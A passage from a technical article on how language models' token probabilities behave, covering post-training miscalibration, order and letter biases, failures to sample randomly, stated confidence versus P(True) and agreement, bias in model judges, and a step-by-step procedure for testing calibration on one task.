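| After further pretraining, mainly on code | 0.168 |
| Post-trained version | 0.540 |

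Every stage of OLMo's post-training increased the error, much as post-training usually worsens calibration on factual questions. Further pretraining of Qwen did not increase it, so more training alone does not explain the rise. The base models were given three solved examples and the post-trained models were given a chat prompt, which could account for part of the gap. To rule this out, the researchers kept the base model's prompt and added the weight changes from post-training in steps. The error still rose, from 0.198 to 0.459 in Qwen and from 0.236 to 0.317 in OLMo after training on examples.

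The first-token probabilities show the same change. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%. The post-trained version put 66% on one digit and 31% on another.

Some newer models can sample to some extent. On the 70/30 target, GPT-5.4 gave its most frequent answer 77% of the time, which is close to correct, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude always answered 47, while GPT-5.4's most frequent answer, 73, made up only 11% of its replies. Both models described all the targets almost perfectly.

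### Choosing an answer or reporting the odds

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, object to reading such concentrated outputs as errors about probability. They distinguish three tasks that produce the same kind of output. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model continuing a text in which someone reports a toss should give "heads" a probability of about 70%, provided that people report tosses faithfully. A model predicting the toss should always answer "heads", because that answer is right most often, so its probability for "heads" should be 100% even if it represents the odds correctly. Only a model asked to report the odds should answer "70%" in words.

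A model guessing the colour of a randomly drawn marble is right most often if it always names the more numerous colour. Wagner and Abend therefore call it a "category error" to treat the high token probabilities of post-trained models as overconfidence. They recommend asking the model to state the odds, although they concede that models often state probabilities badly too.

This objection is harder to apply to the marble test, because the stories describe a colour that someone has already seen, which is closer to reporting than to predicting, and the prompts asked for matching probabilities. A model that puts all its probability on the more common colour has not done what the prompt asked. But a model can fail to follow an unusual instruction about its own output probabilities without believing that red is nearly certain.

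An experiment by Jang and colleagues suggests that GPT-4o treats stated odds as a hint about which answer to give. When they changed the odds from 70% A and 30% B to the reverse, it switched from always answering A to always answering B. Stating 70% for A also widened A's lead over B from 6.5 logits to 14.75, although the correct lead for those odds is 0.85. Trying to pick the single best answer would explain these results, while a false belief about the odds would not.

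GPT-5.2's consistent choice of the larger number is therefore not evidence of a false belief. Neither is the 99.7% on red, since red was more likely by one marble. Red was also the second colour named, so that example alone can't show whether the number, the colour or the order determined the answer.

The objection does not apply to the effects of order and colour, because they change the output when the odds stay the same. GPT-4o-mini gave purple 99.8%, which is wrong under either reading, because white was the better guess and the correct probability of purple was 34%. GPT-4.1-mini's preference for the first item is wrong in the same way whenever the first number is smaller. Over the number pairs in the original test, always naming the first colour would be right about half of the time, compared with about two-thirds of the time for always naming the more numerous colour.

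Wording can have a similar effect. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked models to produce a 0 or a 1 with a stated probability. Llama 3.1 70B produced too many 1s when the prompt mentioned only the probability of a 1, and its frequencies were off by 25 percentage points on average. The best of the wordings that stated both probabilities reduced the average error to 12 points. No single wording was best for all four models, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

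When all the options are equally likely, always giving the same answer is not a mistake if the only goal is to guess right. But the odds can't explain which answer a model gives, so the choice reveals the model's prior. Gu, De and colleagues asked models for a random pick from "left, right, up, down, fire", and the models favoured "up". When the list began "up, down, left, right", they favoured "left" and "right". The models favoured words near the middle of the list both times, even though the order had changed.

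Always giving one answer is not defensible when the task requires an unpredictable choice. In another of their tests, they asked a model to choose which of four servers, A to D, to inspect. They told it that an attacker would exploit any pattern and that it should choose each server with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose C 70% of the time and B 30%, and almost never chose A or D. An attacker who knew this could strike D and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the model chose evenly.

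Models show the same weakness when they write multiple-choice tests. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) found that models failed to spread the correct answers evenly over the positions when asked to. The Gemini models also tended to put the correct answer at C, the third position, in questions they wrote.

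## Using the probabilities as a confidence signal

A company that sorts customer messages with a language model can accept the answers the model is confident about and send the rest to an employee. This works only if right answers tend to get a higher confidence than wrong ones. To predict how many accepted answers will be wrong, the company also needs the confidence to be calibrated, so that answers given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The confidence should also stay the same when someone reorders the options or rewords the request, since neither change affects which answer is right.

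A signal can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and compare two confidence signals for its answers:

| Signal | Confidence in the 80 right answers | Confidence in the 20 wrong answers | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The first signal is perfect for finding the 20 answers to check, but a user who read its probabilities literally would expect only about one error. The second gives the right number of errors but doesn't show which answers are wrong. Neither column measures whether an answer's probability stays the same when the options are reordered. The same right answer might get 0.95 at A and 0.60 at D, so an acceptance threshold of 0.90 would pass it in one order and reject it in the other.

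Ranking answers by how likely they are to be right is enough for choosing the 50 most doubtful ones to check. Calibration is also needed when the decision to check depends on costs. If an error costs ten times as much as a check, checking is worthwhile unless the answer has more than a 90% chance of being right. With an overconfident model, too many answers will be accepted unchecked.

*JEV versus LLMs* shows that models can differ much more in calibration than in AUC. The models reproduced experts' ratings of political institutions in 171 countries. GPT-6 Luna gave its chosen rating an average probability of 0.91 but matched the experts 52% of the time, for an ECE of 0.39. Jev, the commercial model that returns a probability for every supplied option, had an ECE of 0.057. The AUCs were 0.612 for Luna and 0.692 for Jev.

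### Whether removing the prior helps

Dividing out a letter prior can change how a model's answers rank by confidence, even when it doesn't change which answers the model picks. Suppose a model's prior favours A over each other letter by two to one. On one question it gives A 0.70 and B 0.30, and on another it gives C 0.60 and B 0.40. After dividing by the prior and renormalising, A has 0.54 and C still has 0.60, so the second answer now ranks as more trustworthy.

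There is little evidence that this matters in practice. PriDe barely reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's overconfidence, and the studies of prior correction mostly measured accuracy and bias, not whether correction made the probabilities more useful for finding errors.

Chen, Ju and Qi (2026), in *How Confident Is the First Token?*, put a prior into the confidence measure itself. Their system classifies texts, and it looks up similar labelled examples whenever its first answer seems doubtful. To measure doubt, they start from the *entropy* $H$ of the first token's distribution, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. They compute it over the 50 most probable tokens and combine it with the frequency of the predicted class:

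$$U(x, y) = \log_{10}\!\left(H \cdot (1 - \pi_y)^2 + \varepsilon\right).$$

Here $\pi_y$ is the share of labelled examples in class $y$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. A higher $U$ means more uncertainty. With an entropy of 0.5 bits, $U$ is −1.10 for a class with 60% of the examples and −0.35 for a class with 5%. The same entropy therefore counts as riskier when the model predicts a rare class.

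Adding the class frequency improved error detection. The average AUC over six datasets rose from 0.731 to 0.747 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.710 to 0.749 for Llama 3 8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average ECE fell from 0.194 to 0.180 and the average Brier score from 0.206 to 0.192.

About nine-tenths of the improvement in both calibration measures comes from one dataset, CB, where the ECE fell from 0.205 to 0.125. The CB test set seems to have only 56 items, since the main accuracies on it are multiples of 1/56. The answers may also have changed along with the confidence. On CB the complete system was right 82.1% of the time with the class frequency and 60.7% without it, because a different measure of doubt sends different texts to the second step. $U$ is a logarithm and usually negative, so the ECE must have been computed from some other probability that the system produces.

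For questions with four lettered options in shuffled order, the formula ranks answers in the same order as entropy alone. Each letter is correct 25% of the time, so the factor $(1-\pi_y)^2$ is 0.56 for all of them. The factor corrects for how common a class is in the data, not for the model's own preference for a letter, so a model that put 99% on A for every question would still look certain on all of them.

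### Averaging over both orders

Averaging over orders does address the model's own preference. *JEV versus LLMs* tried this on pairs of survey answers about interest rates, where the models had to pick the answer that showed more knowledge. The comparison used 460 human judgements of 243 pairs. These are the calibration errors:

| Model | One order | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.145 | 0.114 |
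| Jev | 0.071 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.011 | 0.049 |

Luna and Jev are about equally well calibrated after averaging, mostly because Jev's calibration got worse. Averaging flattens the probabilities, which suits an overconfident model like Luna better than one that was already well calibrated, like Jev. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, was better calibrated than the dedicated classifier with or without averaging.

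The samples are small. Even a perfectly calibrated model whose answers fell evenly into five bins would show an error of about 0.03 on 460 judgements by chance, so Qwen's low error of 0.011 is partly luck. The human judgements are also noisy, since two judgements of the same pair agreed only 75.2% of the time. A probability near one is therefore too high for many pairs, however good the model is.

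On all eight tasks with human labels, each asked in one order, Luna had a higher calibration error than Jev. Qwen's error was lower than Jev's on the four tasks that compare two texts, but higher on three of the four that label a single text. Luna's error seems to come from giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1. When the models judged which of two European parties was more right-wing, 74% of Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18% of Jev's and 16% of Qwen's.

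Asking about each pair again in the reverse order isn't always worthwhile. On 27,367 survey pairs, Jev's choice changed with the order 37% of the time when its probability was below 0.50, which was possible because Jev could also answer "equal". The choice changed 11% of the time between 0.50 and 0.70, and almost never above 0.85. Asking again only when the probability was below 0.70 would have caught 98% of the changes with an average of 1.3 calls per pair instead of 2. This method requires informative probabilities, so it may fail for a model like Luna, whose probabilities are nearly always close to 1.

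### Can Jev be calibrated for data it has not seen?

TypeSafe, the company behind Jev, advertises "calibrated probabilities" and attributes them to a training method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. It has not published the reward or the training data. In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) objects that calibration is a property of a model and a dataset together. Two companies that send Jev the same email get the same probability of spam, even if the rest of their mail differs, so Jev's probabilities can be calibrated for one company's mail but not the other's.

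If Jev gave every email its exact chance of being spam, and both companies defined spam the same way, its probabilities would be calibrated for both, whatever mail each received. Calibration can fail when Jev gives the same probability to emails with different chances of being spam. Suppose it gives 0.7 to two kinds of email, one of which is spam 90% of the time and the other 50%. If a company receives equal numbers of both, 70% of them will be spam, and 0.7 is correct. If it receives three of the first kind for every one of the second, 80% will be spam. No real classifier tells every kind of text apart, so Molas is right that none can be calibrated everywhere, but the size of the error on a new task needs to be measured.

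Molas also cites a report that Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads. A difference in data can't explain that, because the correct probability follows from the prompt. It might be acceptable for a chat model to just name its best guess, but Jev is sold mainly for its probabilities.

Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, measured Jev's calibration error on one task, sorting messages from a public dataset into 77 categories. Answers with a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Fitting a single temperature to 50 labelled messages, the simplest correction, reduced the calibration error by only a third. On this task, Jev's probabilities were therefore useful for ranking answers, but their values needed correcting.

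Molas recommends *Platt scaling*, which passes the model's score $s$ through a logistic curve, $1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to a few hundred labelled examples. The slope $a$ rescales the score, as a temperature does. The constant $b$ can raise or lower all the probabilities, which a temperature can't do, so it also corrects for a category that is more common in the user's data than the model's probabilities imply. Platt scaling doesn't correct a dependence on order, and reordering had a large effect on Jev's answers to examination questions.

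### Asking the model how sure it is

Some models return no token probabilities, but any chat model can state its confidence in an answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* tested this in 2023 on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Claude 1 and Claude 2. According to *JEV versus LLMs*, that study found that the stated confidence was often better calibrated than answer probabilities estimated from repeated samples, in some cases with half the error.

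*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three such signals on 99 trivia questions with free answers. The first was the confidence a model stated along with its answer. The second, known as *P(True)*, was the probability the model gave in a second call that this answer was true. The third was agreement, measured as the share of matching answers when the model answered the question three more times.

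| Model | Signal | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| DeepSeek Flash | P(True) | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated confidence | 0.937 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | P(True) | 0.959 | 0.075 | 0.061 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement | 0.790 | 0.144 | 0.148 |

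The signal that takes the least compute did well in both models. P(True) also ranked DeepSeek's answers well, but it averaged 0.776, while 90.9% of the answers were right. Its Brier score was worse than the 0.083 that a constant confidence of 90.9% would have given. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so small differences between the AUCs mean little.

Both kinds of self-report depend on how the question is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and rephrased the P(True) question, or asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from one. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A user who sets a threshold with one wording should keep that wording.

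Smaller open models did much worse in other tests. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had six post-trained models judge all four options of MMLU questions, the ECE was between 0.41 and 0.71 for stated percentages and between 0.11 and 0.65 for P(True). This test is harder because three of the four options are wrong and the models tend to rate as correct any answer the conversation presents as their own. The trivia tests used easy questions and stronger models, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the test.

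### Why agreement misses repeated errors

Agreement was the weakest signal for ranking in the trivia test, although it required the most calls. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three extra answers. A right answer can at best tie with an error that has full agreement, and a tie counts half toward the AUC. These four errors alone limit DeepSeek's AUC for agreement to 0.78, and the measured value was 0.765. Two of Sonnet's eight errors also had full agreement.

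More samples would not remove this limit. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with perfect consistency and gets 95 right. Any signal based only on consistency must give all 100 answers the same confidence. A confidence of 0.95 would be calibrated, but it wouldn't distinguish the five errors from the correct answers.

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering, how much probability they would give the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with that probability (0.04). After training, a LoRA adapter and a linear probe on the network's final state predicted it with a correlation of 0.73 on topics held out from training. Part of the gain may come from the change of method, since confidence was a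 written number before training and a probe's output afterwards.

They then asked what the predictions followed. Besides the probability of the right option, which they call accuracy, they computed the *output consistency*:

$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H(q)}{\log K},$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the probabilities over the $K$ options. It is zero when all options are equally likely and one when a single option has everything, whether or not that option is right.

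For Qwen3.5-9B, the predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency on arithmetic, but at 0.81 and 0.94 on medical questions. The arithmetic test questions were close to the training questions, while the medical ones came from specialities that the training set left out. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions also tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all test questions, predictions came closer to consistency the further a question was from the training data.

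The model's accuracy was near zero on many of the medical questions because it reliably chose the same wrong option. The trained predictor gave these questions high confidence and never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. Yax and colleagues explain that a model may be as confident in a false answer as in a true one, so its internal state doesn't indicate the error. The predictor can still predict such errors on questions similar to its training data, because it has learned which kinds of question the model gets wrong.

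Reordering the options can reveal errors that are consistent because the model favors a letter. A model that always assigns 0.95 to A and divides the rest evenly has an output consistency of 0.82 on every question, but rotating the options exposes the preference because the chosen content changes. Yax and colleagues do not describe reordering the options, so a letter prior may account for part of the consistency that their predictors tracked. Reordering does not reveal errors that follow the content, and about one in five of GPT-6.1-sol's stable answers were errors of this kind. Finding them requires information from outside the model, so Meyer and colleagues recommend using confidence to decide when to check an answer against other sources.

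### Order bias in models used as judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge that compares two texts, and they turn its choices into scores. The usual tool is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each text a score such that the difference between two scores is the log-odds that one beats the other. A judge that favours the first place adds a constant $b$ to the comparison. If A comes first,

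$$\log \frac{p(\text{A wins})}{p(\text{B wins})} = s_A - s_B + b,$$

and if B comes first, the constant counts against A. Asking in both orders separates the two parts. Suppose A wins with probability 0.80 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.20. Half their sum is 0.59, which corresponds to a probability of 0.64 for A. Half their difference is 0.79, so this judge would give the first of two equally good texts 69%.

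The direction of the bias varies between judges and between tasks. On the 460 judgements about interest rates, Luna and Qwen3.8-27B agreed with the human raters almost equally often, 78.0% and 78.7% of the time. But their published precision and recall imply that Luna chose the first text about 20% more often than the raters did, and Qwen about 21% less often. In the comparisons of European parties, Luna instead chose the second party too often.

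How much this distorts the scores depends on the study's design. In the survey study, Jev slightly favored the second text, yet its scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982. Each text was compared with 20 others chosen at random, which spreads the effect. The party study ordered parties by country and then by name, so a preference for one position would raise or lower the scores of parties early in that order together. It would also shift the score of a new chatbot that a developer always lists first.

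Answer letters can bias a judge in the same way. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, measured how Llama 2's preference for the label B affected its classification of film reviews. With the labels "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive", the 7-billion-parameter chat model recognised 100% of the positive reviews and 15% of the negative ones. With N and P in place of A and B, it recognised 75% of the positive reviews and 96% of the negative ones. They recommend varying both the letters and the order as standard practice, and comparing a sample of the judge's decisions with human ones, separately for each class.

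### Testing one model on one task

The following test suits a four-option task and a model that returns token probabilities.

1. Collect 400 questions with known answers from the task itself. Fix the prompt and the model version, and set 100 questions aside for fitting corrections.
2. Ask every question in all four rotations, which takes 1,600 calls. Record the letter probabilities and the letter mass. Let the model write a full answer to 50 of the questions as well, and check that it names the same option.
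3. Ask every question once more in the original order, for another 400 calls. If answers change more often between two orders than between two identical prompts, the order is responsible.
4. On the 100 fitting questions, estimate the letter prior by averaging the log-probabilities at each letter. Then fit a temperature to each of three versions of the confidence: from one order, from one order with the prior divided out, and averaged over the rotations.
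5. On the other 300 questions, compute the AUC, the ECE and the Brier score of each version. At an accuracy of $a$, a useful signal should beat the Brier score of a constant confidence, $a(1-a)$.
6. Read the wrong answers that keep a high confidence in all four orders. Some will be mistakes in the answer key. Meyer and colleagues found four such cases among DeepSeek's apparent errors, and each one had looked like overconfidence. The rest are errors that reordering can't find, and they show what a confidence limit will let through.

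With 300 answers in five groups of 60, a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy would still show an ECE of about 0.04. Differences in ECE smaller than this between versions don't justify paying for extra calls.

The whole test takes 2,050 calls. With short prompts, they would cost about three cents at the rate in *JEV versus LLMs*, where 510,681 requests to GPT-6 Luna cost $7.17. They would cost about 16 cents at Islam's rate for Jev, with 77 options in each request. Labelling 400 questions will usually cost far more.

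When token probabilities are unavailable, asking the model to state its confidence along with its answer adds no calls, and P(True) adds one call per answer. Counting how often the model picks each option over repeated replies takes many more. Five replies in each of four rotations make 20 calls per question, or 8,000 for 400 questions, and an option's estimated share can still have a standard error of 11 percentage points. A model that reasons first may write hundreds or thousands of tokens per reply, so the cost can grow much faster than the number of calls.
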